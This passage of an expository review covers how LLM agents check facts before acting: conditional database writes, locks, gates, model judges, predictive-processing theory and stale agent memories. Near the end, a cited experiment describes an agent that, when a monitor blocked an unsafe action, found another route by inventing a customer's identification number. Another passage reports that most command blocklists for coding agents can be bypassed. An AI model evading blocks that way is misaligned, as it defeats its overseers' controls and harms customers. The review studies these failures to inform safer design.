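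Rewriting the requests reduced the number of flawed plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests left the agent little choice of tools. The monitor caught only 14% of the flawed plans. Fusing calls worked better. With all three countermeasures in place, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. Fusing removes only the model's processing time, so another program can still change the record in the remaining 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong nevertheless describe the fused calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between them.

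Agents that use a web browser have a longer gap between checking and acting, and the page keeps changing while the model thinks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. In other tasks, the layout shifted or a login code expired.

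All ten agents failed every test in which a value changed or a code expired. Three coped with shifting layouts because they identified buttons by their identity in the page's code. The other seven clicked a position on the screen, where something else might have appeared.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues then added a program to one of the agents. The program recorded changes to the page while the model was choosing an action and cancelled the action if it found any. The agent then passed all 14 tests, each run ten times, and the program added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt about changing pages had made no measurable difference.

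The program shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. For a fact that changes once every ten hours, that lowers the chance that it changes during the gap from about 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 277,000, which is good enough for many purposes. But changes often aren't random. When concert tickets go on sale, for example, prices and stock change fastest when the most agents are trying to buy.

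Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the timing matters. They ran sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, on a PostgreSQL database. When other programs changed the records at random times, a separate check just before the write left at most 0.2% of attempts unsafe. In one busy test, writing without a check was unsafe 66% of the time. When the researchers timed each change to land exactly between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts were unsafe with or without the check.

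### A write that carries its own condition

A conditional write closes the gap because the database itself makes the check as part of the write. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund and has to wait for approval. Suppose that recording a refund in the database triggers the payment, and that each order has a version number that goes up whenever the order changes. A conditional write then works like this:

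1. The agent reads the order through a program, which notes that the order is at version 11.
2. The agent sees that nobody has refunded the order, proposes the refund and waits.
3. Meanwhile another worker refunds the order, and its version becomes 12.
4. The approval arrives, and the program sends the database one command: record the refund if the order is still at version 11.
5. The database finds version 12, changes nothing and reports that the command had no effect.
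6. The agent reads the order again, sees the refund and drops its proposal.

In SQL, the language most databases use, the command in step 4 could be:

`UPDATE orders SET refunded = true, version = version + 1 WHERE id = 7 AND version = 11`

If nobody had changed the order, the same command would have recorded the refund. The database doesn't let anyone else change the order between the comparison and the write, so there is no gap for this condition. Zheng and colleagues note that several common systems offer conditional writes, including Amazon's DynamoDB database and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. HTTP, the web's protocol, has an "If-Match" header for the same purpose.

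The program has to store the version number itself, because a model may get it wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that used the number in the model's proposal. The small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Sometimes the record's version number had since changed to match the wrong one the model had written, so the check passed. When the program supplied the number it had stored, no unsafe writes got through.

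Version checks also block many writes that would have been fine. In the refund example, the agent is allowed to refund up to £100. If that limit falls to £90, an £80 refund is still valid, but if it falls to £50 it isn't. A version check blocks the refund in both cases because it detects only that something has changed. The condition can instead test the facts that matter, for instance "not yet refunded, and the limit is at least £80".

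The table compares the methods in the tests by Zheng and colleagues where the change happened during the gap. Each method faced 3,520 attempts, and the change was harmless in 1,600 of them. All percentages are out of 3,520.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
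| Write only if the record's version is the same | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the stated facts hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Strict transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Stating the facts almost doubled the number of safely completed operations compared with the version check, but someone has to work out which facts matter. Lyu and colleagues built a program that stores the conditions behind each decision and rechecks only those that a change could affect. It gave the right answer in all 210,000 runs, while a version check made the agent start again after every harmless change. However, the runs repeat only 15 cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the right answers. The experiment therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that people or models can write good ones.

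### Locks and transactions

A program can lock a record so that other programs must wait while it reads the record, checks the condition, and writes. It then releases the lock. This method completed the most operations in the table because the competing change had to wait until the agent's write was finished.

A program can hold a lock on a record for a few milliseconds without much trouble. If it held the lock while a model generated a response or a manager made a decision, nobody else could change the record for seconds or even days. The usual solution is to run the model without a lock, then lock the record only for a final check and the write.

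A transaction groups several reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. At the strictest setting, "serializable", the database also guarantees the same result as if the transactions had run one after another. This helps when a condition depends on more than one record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily budget of 10. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. Both see that 9 credits have been spent and go ahead, which brings the total to 11.

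Version checks on the two accounts wouldn't catch this conflict over the shared total, because each agent changes a different account. If each agent reads the total and records its spending within a serializable transaction, the database lets only one transaction commit. The other has to restart, and the agent then reads a total that shows the budget is used up. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, such transactions typically took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for a conditional write, and both times are tiny next to the time a model spends thinking.

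Peng and Wu object that if programmers write each budget rule into a transaction by hand, the people responsible for the rules can't easily read or change them. Locking the whole system would be simpler, but unrelated work would have to wait. Peng and Wu's program, MasuGate, keeps the rules in short, readable policies. The owners of each database declare which facts a policy depends on, and MasuGate protects only those facts.

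Human approvals, like the agent's own checks, can be out of date by the time the agent acts. If a manager approves a transfer after someone else has spent the last credit, the approval relies on an outdated budget. MasuGate checks the budget again when the approval arrives and refuses the transfer. Another solution is to reserve the credit while the manager decides.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found this fault in many forms. For example, an agent may keep a permission after finishing the subtask that needed it, or keep trusting a plugin because the user approved it once. Rashidi argues that researchers who study these problems separately are often studying the same mistake of checking something once and trusting it forever.

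### What the outside system has to offer

All of these methods need support from the system the agent writes to. A conditional write needs a service that accepts a condition along with the write. A lock protects a fact only if every program that can change it uses the lock. A transaction needs all the relevant facts to be in one database, or in several that can coordinate.

Companies often keep those facts in different places. If the refund limit is stored in a separate policy system, lowering it doesn't change the order's version number, so a conditional write on the order will still go through. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this problem in which a program asked one service for permission and then wrote to another. When someone withdrew the permission in between, the write still went ahead, and 9.1% of all attempts were unsafe. Lyu and colleagues recommend that the final write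 check the versions of both records. If that isn't possible and the action is irreversible, they recommend that the program block it.

Web pages offer even less protection. A browser treats an agent's click like any other, and an agent has no standard way to make a click conditional, such as pressing a button only if the price is still $500. The page's scripts also keep running while the agent decides, so the page can change before the agent clicks. People can usually manage because they notice such changes, and they would find it annoying if a page froze whenever they stopped to think.

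Jiang, Liu and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the button's identity or its position and size. The browser would click only if the condition still held. They also suggest briefly freezing a small part of the page. Either change would protect against the page changing between the agent's check and its click. But the page is only a copy of data on the shop's server. If the price had gone up on the server but not yet on the page, the condition would still hold and the agent would pay more. Only the shop can prevent that, by accepting orders with a maximum price.

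Some actions can't carry a useful condition. An email server, for example, will accept any properly addressed message, whether or not its contents are still true. *Atomix* (2026) points out that an email also can't be taken back once someone has read it. *Atomix* and *Cordon* (2026) both describe systems that separate an agent's actions from their release. In *Cordon*, the agent can draft an email partway through a task, but the system holds the email until it has checked the whole task. This gives the agent time to discover a mistake and cancel. The email can still be out of date when it is sent, because a fact stored elsewhere can change after that check.

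### Fixed gates, model judges and contracts

A database can compare numbers and dates, but it can't check whether a summary is faithful or a plan makes sense. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) therefore uses two kinds of check. A "gate" is a fixed rule in code, such as requiring the answer to a "who" question to be a person or an organisation. A "judge" is a language model that answers one question no rule can settle. Gates run first because they don't need to call a model. A controlling program enforces the verdicts of both, and after a set number of rejections it makes the agent stop and report which check failed.

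Afoud and Wu tested part of this design with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on five questions that each required the agent to link four facts. They ran each question twice. The plain ReAct agent never answered and kept searching until it hit a limit. With gates but no judges, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second round of runs exactly repeated the first, so the agent answered four of the five questions correctly.

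Across all 47 runs in the pilot, the checks led to nine corrected answers, eight of them because of gates. It isn't clear how much of the overall improvement came from the gates. The versions with gates also had a rule that stopped the agent from repeating the same search, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone might have prevented the endless searching. The agent only read information, so the pilot didn't test how well the design protects against harmful writes.

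The judge caught an agent giving placeholder text as its answer, a mistake that all the gates had missed. Afoud and Wu then found that three lines of code could catch it. They suggest using judges during development to find common errors and writing gates to catch as many of these as possible.

Gates will still miss some errors that can't be written as a check. One question required the agent to identify a navigator who had explored the east coast of North America for England. A version of the agent that planned its steps in advance picked the wrong man early on and ended up with James Cook. Every name along the way was real, of the right type and in the source text, so each one passed every gate. In informal trials with larger models, such wrong answers were more common, and sometimes only the judge rejected them.

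Contracts apply the idea of gates to individual tools. They come from Tony Hoare's 1969 method for proving programs correct. Each tool has a precondition, which must be true before the agent calls the tool, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. *ToolGate*, which shares its name with the project for image agents, keeps a record of facts it treats as verified. It lets the agent call a tool only if the record satisfies the precondition, and it adds the result to the record only if the result satisfies the postcondition.

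With GPT-5.2, *ToolGate* completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three groups from MCP-Universe, a benchmark of realistic tools, compared with 37.6% without contracts. Removing only the preconditions lowered the score to 52.5%, and removing only the postconditions lowered it to 46.2%. The contracts rejected 29.4% of the agent's tool calls, often because the agent had invented a value or the tool had returned nothing.

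These contracts help an agent reason from sound information, but they don't close the check-to-use gap. The system tests each precondition against its own record, so if the record lists a meeting room as free, the check passes even if a colleague has just booked the room. The test environments were largely static, so we can learn little about this weakness from the experiments. When a write fails its postcondition, the system can discard the result, but the write has already happened.

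### What the condition leaves out

A conditional write guarantees only what its condition checks. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five hazards that their conditions didn't cover. In one, a program checked that no job was using a file, but a new job started using it before the program deleted the file. In another, the approval for granting a role had expired. The harmful write went through in every trial of all five hazards.

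The cruder version check blocked three of the five hazards, because in those cases the record itself had changed. It missed the other two, the file in use and a quota that had run out, because those facts were stored in other tables. Version checks block many harmless writes, but they can catch a problem that nobody thought of, so there is a case for using them where a mistake would be very serious.

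To repair the condition, the researchers added a rule that no job may be using the file. This worked if the new job had already been recorded, but when starting the job overlapped with deleting the file, the program still deleted the file in every trial. The repair became reliable only when the program that starts jobs and the program that deletes files both had to lock the same record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds but required changes to both programs.

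Badly written rules are common. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project that tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands for coding agents and found that between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. According to Rashidi, none of the 39 papers on protecting agents deals with the possibility that the person writing the rules makes a mistake.

Language models could help write the rules, but they make mistakes too. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that writing the specification is the main bottleneck. In one test they cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically correct 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Any errors that remain would still be dangerous,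 because a program that perfectly enforces the wrong rule will report that everything is fine.

Long tasks are also harder to check. A gate that limits each transfer to 10 credits won't stop an agent from making twenty transfers unless another rule limits the total. Ideally a verifier would check the whole plan, but the number of situations it has to consider grows very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. Dantas and colleagues estimate that present systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a large programming task may take hundreds. Agents also tend to choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is often no complete plan to verify. Checks that run alongside the agent don't need a complete plan, but their guarantees cover only one step or a few.

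Blocking a bad action doesn't by itself get the task done. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions in simulated customer transactions. In most settings, the agent still completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agent often tried another, for example by inventing a customer's identification number. The experiment used two fairly small models and nobody has repeated it, so Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very weak. Agent-C, another system they reviewed, replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the share of tasks completed.

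When a program refuses an agent's write, the refusal message can greatly affect whether the agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and counted how often the agent retried them. When the message gave only the fact that the version had changed, and the agent then saw an out-of-date copy of the record, it retried 48.2% of the time. When the message gave the failed condition and the current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

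## Whether the loop follows from predictive processing

Conditional writes and locks come from database engineering and can be justified without a theory of the brain. Agents that forecast the results of their actions, or weigh their uncertainty before a probe, much more closely resemble the brain as predictive processing describes it. If predictive processing implied that an agent should verify before it acts, evidence about brains would support such loops, and designers could use the theory to work out details. If the two are only similar, the loops have to be justified by their own test results.

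### What they have in common

Schema's agent predicts, compares and revises, as the brain does in predictive processing. The theory also offers a reason to look before acting. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that minimises expected free energy, the score Dutta and colleagues use to choose probes. This agent gathers information until there is nothing more to learn, then pursues its goals. Minimising one quantity produces both phases, so the agent needs no separate rule for switching between them.

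*Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* (Pezzulo, 2017) extends this to choices that animals and people work out in their heads. A rat that hasn't yet learned where the food is will stop at a fork in a maze and look left and right. Meanwhile, place cells in its hippocampus, which represent locations, fire in sequence for one branch and then the other. Pezzulo treats looking around and searching memory as two ways to make a belief precise enough for a choice, and ACCORD's grounding agent does both.

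Pezzulo suggests that an agent could hold a prior about how precise its beliefs must be before it chooses. This is very close to a verify-before-act loop, but Pezzulo adds that it remains open whether such schemes are efficient and whether evidence supports them.

### Perception approves nothing

In perception, the brain predicts input it is already receiving, which Clark calls "predicting the present". Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, illustrates this with Rao and Ballard's network, which adjusts its estimate of a still image without predicting what comes next. An agent, by contrast, forecasts what a command will do before the command runs.

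In perception, a prediction error changes the guess as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a check. If the new guess is also wrong, the next error corrects it. Designers, by contrast, make an agent check before it writes because they can't count on correcting the write afterwards.

Brette also argues that useful forecasts are usually conditional. Someone who sees dark clouds predicts that they will get wet without an umbrella and stay dry with one. Active inference treats goals as predictions, so on this account the person takes the umbrella because they expect to stay dry. Brette objects that this only renames the goal and leaves out the forecast of getting wet, which made the umbrella worth taking. The objection holds against the original network and the slogan that actions fulfil predictions. It is weaker against expected free energy, which is used to compare what would happen under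 different actions.

### Movement makes its own prediction true

The theory's account of movement is even less like checking before acting. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that the motor cortex sends predictions of proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and what forces act on them, rather than commands to the muscles. The spinal cord compares these predictions with signals from the muscles, and a reflex moves the limb until the two agree.

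Clark explains how movement differs from perception with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Perception is like listing what is already in a shopping basket, so the list is wrong if the two don't match. Movement is like filling the basket from a list, so a mismatch means the basket is wrong.

For the arm to move, the prediction that it will move has to outweigh the evidence that it is still. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, argue that the brain achieves this by lowering the precision of its sensations during movement, which they call sensory attenuation. They simulated a person who expects to press with a certain force, and the person pressed as predicted when attenuation was strong. They report a "failure of movement" when it was much weaker, although their graph across many settings shows about half the full movement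 at that same level of attenuation. Either way, the simulated person moved less when they trusted their body's signals more.

Attenuation could explain why it is almost impossible to tickle oneself. It could also explain why people press too hard when they try to reproduce a force they have just felt by pressing on their own skin, as if their own pressure felt weaker. People with schizophrenia match the force more accurately. When Brown and colleagues removed attenuation from the simulation and made the prior beliefs more precise to compensate, the error disappeared, but the simulated person now wrongly inferred that an outside force was pushing back.

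A software agent that copied this account literally would start by believing it had sent an invoice, discount the evidence that it hadn't, and then send the invoice to make the belief true. A verify-before-act loop does nearly the opposite, because it gives the most weight to evidence about the present just before the agent acts.

The contrast is limited because attenuation applies to sensations from the moving body, and someone who reaches for a cup still has to know where the cup is. Defenders of the theory can also reply that a person looks and decides before discounting the signals from the resting arm. Pezzulo writes that active inference always optimises the precision of the relevant beliefs before a choice.

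Predictive processing doesn't recommend acting blindly, but it doesn't supply an approval stage either. In active inference, the agent chooses between a probe and other actions by comparing them on the same score, and nothing blocks a write when the agent is confident and wrong.

Vance doubts that movement works this way. People correct a reach while the arm is moving, so the brain has to predict both where the arm is and where it should be. In active inference, one pathway carries both predictions and would have to switch between them repeatedly during the reach. Vance proposes separate pathways, as in standard control theory. In this account, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict the resulting sensations.

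Vance supports this with studies of patients who have lost proprioception in their limbs. With his eyes closed, one man could still reach as accurately as other people if he moved fast. If movement depends on comparing a prediction with signals from the muscles, losing those signals should have spoiled his fast movements too. Evidence from a few unusual patients can't settle how everyone's motor system works, but it is a real difficulty for active inference.

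EOCV already has the arrangement Vance describes, since its model outputs an action and a separate prediction of the result. A designer can therefore accept that brains minimise prediction error and still reject active inference as a guide to building agents.

### Where else the loop came from

Each part of the loop has a precursor that predates predictive processing. In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published the reafference principle, which explains how an animal tells its own movement from movement in the world. Mittelstaedt had twisted a fly's head upside down and fixed it there. When the fly tried to move, it spun in circles. They concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to cancel the sensation it expects. With the head upside down, the sensation was reversed, so each correction made the turn worse. Normally, any sensation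 left after the cancellation comes from outside the animal, much as an agent learns something it didn't know from an unexpected result.

In their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a basic unit of behaviour that puts a test before the action, which they called "test, operate, test, exit". A carpenter checks whether a nail sticks up, hits it if it does, checks again, and stops when the nail is flush. The only thing the carpenter has to predict is what a finished nail looks like.

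In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of a fact before learning it. In his example, a company bids for a contract. The work could cost it anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning the cost first would add only 0.01 to the expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 0.28. If the company measures both to the same accuracy, the rival bid gives it only one more bit of information than the cost does, but adds 27 times as much to its expected profit.

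By the early 1970s, robot engineers were monitoring plans as they ran. At the Stanford Research Institute, a program called PLANEX carried out plans for the robot Shakey. For each point in a plan, it stored the conditions needed for the rest of the plan to work. Before each action, it looked for the latest point whose conditions all held in the robot's model of the world. The robot could then skip an unnecessary step or repeat one that had failed. If the model was out of date, PLANEX could accept a condition that no longer held in the room.

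Researchers in predictive processing acknowledge many of these earlier sources. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* treats the copied motor command as equivalent to a prediction. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, which models how the eyes search a scene, cites Howard on choosing what to sample. Brown and colleagues point out that their equation for perception has the same form as the Kalman–Bucy filter, a method from around 1960 that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

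The theory's own contribution is to combine these ideas and propose that the brain uses them all for one purpose. This matters a great deal to neuroscience but helps a designer less, because combining the ideas doesn't make the calculations easier. Clark quotes Friston's remark that there is "no free lunch" in replacing costs with prior beliefs, since the problem stays just as complex. The terms in the mathematics are also open to more than one interpretation. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, show that one can also read the information terms in such models as the cost of processing information.

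Agent experiments don't yet show that the theory's ingredients are necessary. BlackSwan's ablation, for example, never removed the prediction step.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

If predictive processing could explain any result, it couldn't recommend one design over another. Critics often raise the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room forever. Defenders reply that people expect light and food, so the dark room would surprise them. Brette objects that anyone can rescue the theory by adding whatever expectation the facts require. Vance finds a version of the reply promising for needs such as blood sugar, where the body can't revise the level it expects, so the creature has to eat. But most goals are flexible, so this version doesn't explain ordinary action.

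*Predict this* (Samara, 2026) shows how the same problem affects experiments. Suppose anxious people do worse at sensing their heartbeat. One researcher could say that their prior beliefs about danger are too precise, and another that their bodily signals aren't precise enough. Both explanations use the theory's vocabulary and fit the result. Researchers can distinguish them only by changing people's expectations and the quality of the signal separately. Changing expectations should have the larger effect if the priors are at fault, and the smaller effect if the signals are.

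Samara asks researchers to make five commitments:

1. What does the brain predict, and over what timescale?
2. What measurement stands for prediction error, and which way should it move?
3. Which kind of uncertainty or precision matters, and how will the study change or measure it?
4. Does the error shrink through perception, learning, action or gathering more information?
5. What result would favour this explanation over a rival?

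The last one matters most, because the others only make the claim clear. Samara's example of a study that meets all five is a pair of brain-scanning experiments by Tabas and von Kriegstein. They gave listeners conflicting expectations about the next sound, one from the pattern so far and one from the task instructions. Responses in the auditory pathway fitted a combination of the two better than either alone. So researchers can test particular claims within the theory, even if the framework as a whole is easy to adjust to fit different results.

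Designers could use the same list. Suppose an agent reads that a guest has cancelled and charges the guest anyway. One possible explanation is that its prior belief was too precise. Another is that the message was buried in a long context and the model didn't use it. Repeating the message just before the charge would distinguish the two, because it should help a lot if the message was buried and much less if the prior was too precise.

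The evidence for parts of the theory is uneven. Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, had ten language models score how far 31 studies agreed with three of the theory's hypotheses. For simple surprises, such as a new tone after several identical ones, the average score was 0.51 for the claim that errors travel up the brain's hierarchy, 0.46 for the claim that prediction suppresses expected signals, and only 0.31 for the claim that such error signals occur throughout the brain.

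All three averages were lower for surprises that break a longer pattern, which are closer to what an agent forecasts. The scores measure agreement, not strength of evidence. The broadest claim received the least support, even though the set somewhat favors the theory and includes papers by Friston and Spratling that helped to develop it.

### A predictor with its controls outside

An agent is also structured differently from a brain. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) argues that brains evolved to control behaviour and predict only because it helps them do so. Fast circuits in the spinal cord keep the body upright while slower circuits choose what to do, and each layer keeps its own internal state. A language model first learns to predict text. Engineers then surround it with a program that runs its tools, stores its memories, grants permissions and determines when to stop. The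 paper names this split between model and program after Descartes, who separated mind from body.

The model gets information about its controls only from what the program writes into its context, so small changes to a prompt's format can change its behaviour. A model can also describe a procedure fluently yet predict poorly whether it will work on a particular system, because it was trained mostly on records of what people did. Training on live tasks can reduce this problem, but the model remains separate from the program that controls it as long as permissions, memory and stopping rules stay in that program.

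The split helps with verification because engineers can log every tool call, restrict access, and put a gate where the model can't overrule it. A brain has no such place, because its predicting and controlling parts are tightly connected. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also considers "integrated agents", which would learn to handle more of their own memory and control. These might cope better with constant feedback but would be harder to constrain or audit. Making an agent more like a brain could therefore leave fewer places for an outside check.

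In March 2025, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that agentic systems were not known to use explicit hierarchical predictive processing. Dutta and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues have since built agents that come closer, but neither agent has a stack of predicting layers like Rao and Ballard's network. The designs by Rao and colleagues and by Wen are still proposals. The remark still seems to hold for working agents built on language models, though an unpublished system could be an exception.

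### A design choice that could settle it

Samara's fifth commitment suggests a test of whether predictive processing has any distinctive use for designers. The theory should support some design choice that decision theory and control engineering would not.

One candidate is gathering information for its own sake. Expected free energy can favour the unreliable room check, while Howard's rule rejects it because the result can't change the booking. For a single booking, Howard's rule is right. If the agent will face other tasks later, the extra knowledge might be useful, but a decision theorist could include those tasks in the calculation. Reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus would also favour the check, so if the check did help, that wouldn't be evidence for predictive processing in particular.

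Sensory attenuation is more distinctive. Control engineers normally weight a measurement by how noisy it is and don't distrust it just because the machine is moving. Brown and colleagues point out that people become less sensitive to an experimenter's touches on a moving limb, and even to touches up to 400 milliseconds before the movement starts. A copy of the motor command can't predict those touches, so simple cancellation doesn't explain the effect.

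Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. Halfway through, the old table is gone and the new one is nearly empty, so a check written for the finished state would indicate a serious failure. A designer who copied attenuation would have the agent give less weight to all such observations until the move is complete, whereas a control engineer would have it predict each intermediate state and stop whenever the actual state differs.

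A trial could compare the two agents on a test copy of the system while another program deletes records during some of the moves. The attenuated agent should finish the undisturbed moves but tend to miss the deletions. The forecasting agent should catch more deletions if it predicts the intermediate states well. If it predicts them poorly, it may keep stopping halfway and leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Attenuation would be worth copying if it still led to less damage overall after engineers had tuned the other agent's forecasts and stopping rule as well as they could.

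## Whether an agent can tell which of its beliefs are stale

An agent that verifies before acting cannot check everything it believes. Choosing what to check is hard because a belief stays the same when the world changes. If an agent saved a colleague's phone number last month, the record looks the same whether or not the colleague has a new number today.

An agent needs a later clue or a new lookup to discover that a belief has become stale. It also has to connect the clue with that belief, or pick that belief to look up.

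### Noticing that something has changed

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models make that connection. In one of their examples, a user mentions cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions having broken a leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but a good assistant should work it out. The benchmark has 400 such cases, which the researchers hid in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each case comes with three questions:

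1. Does the user still cycle to work? The model should notice that the belief is out of date.
2. Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike? The model should reject the assumption.
3. Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? The model should adapt without a reminder of either remark.

The table gives the share of correct answers. The last two rows are for memory systems, programs that store and retrieve what a user has told an assistant. Both used the older model GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% overall without them.

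| System | Notices | Rejects the assumption | Adapts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, usually answered correctly when asked whether an old belief still held, but usually accepted the belief when the question was worded as if it were still true. This is worrying for agents because people's requests are full of assumptions. For example, someone who asks an agent to "send the contract to Maria's office" assumes that Maria still works there.

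Some of the marking is debatable. For example, a bike may need maintenance even while its owner has a broken leg. In another case, the model is expected to conclude that a user who found a desert scorpion in their boot no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. The models tested date from early 2026, and their scores varied so much that newer ones may do far better.

Memory systems do well on more direct questions. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), the best system, A-MEM, answered 88.4% of the questions correctly. Most systems could give a fact's current value and tell whether it had changed, but they were worse at identifying where a fact came from and when. A-MEM scored only 5.1% on STALE. The two tests used different language models to write the answers, so the difference in questions may not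 explain the whole gap.

These systems struggle partly because they usually find memories by searching for stored text that resembles the question, and the old and new versions of a fact resemble it about equally. In *StaleBench* (2026), such a search returned the stale version 53% of the time. Finding the new version doesn't ensure a correct answer either. On questions that assumed the old belief, LightMem found the new remark in 77.5% of cases, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. It had kept both versions without choosing between them. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often found the old one among its closest matches, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

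CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, decides which memories are stale as soon as new information arrives. A language model looks for older memories that the information might affect, even indirectly, and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or unknown. This made CUPMem much better at rejecting false assumptions. But it adapted its advice in only 37.5% of cases, well below Gemini, so labeling a memory correctly doesn't guarantee a correct action.

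An agent also has to know when to search its memory for a change. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans a hike and then cancels it. If the agent finds the plan but not the cancellation, it will give advice for a hike that isn't happening. Mullick and Tüzün gave language models a summary of a memory store. The summary listed how many records were active, replaced, cancelled and expired, and named some of the facts without giving their values. The models then estimated the chance that the store held something the agent should no longer use.

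When the list of replaced facts was short, none of the five models reliably beat a simple program that compared the question with the names on the list. Scores depended more on what the store had recorded. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.73 and 0.82 with an accurate summary, but 0.60 and 0.71 with the information that one real memory system keeps about its records. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

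### When the agent has only an old note

Sometimes an agent gets no clue that a belief is stale. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which rewrite conversations as short statements of fact. Early in each conversation, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator. She had lost that role by the time an agent had to decide on her access requests.

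If the same conversation mentioned the change in Alice's role, both mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. If the change happened somewhere the agent couldn't see, both products kept the statement that Alice "was promoted to admin and is handling deploys", with no sign that it was old. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The test was small, with four conversations in each condition, but it is clear enough that the agent made these errors because its only evidence about Alice's role was out of date.

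Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested what happens when the agent also has current evidence. In one scenario, a model has to book a meeting room. The prompt always includes a calendar entry with the right answer, Room B, so the model doesn't have to decide to look it up. Only the stored memory varies: it is absent, gives Room B, gives Room A, or lists both. A separate set of scenarios has no current source.

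The researchers used four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading models. The table shows how often each followed the stale memory.

| What the model had | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a stale note | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| A stale note and a current entry | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A current entry and a stale note that looked newer | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

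The models in the top row had little choice but to rely on the note, because they had to pick one of three options and had no other evidence. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the results instead show that a model can't recognise a stale fact by inspecting it.

When the three larger models had a current calendar entry to compare, they ignored an ordinary stale note, but they were also the most easily misled by a false date. In the most misleading version, the 8B model followed the stale note every time. The larger models read the dates correctly, and preferring the later of two records is normally sensible. The false date had this effect even when it was only one day after the calendar entry's date, and a bigger difference added little.

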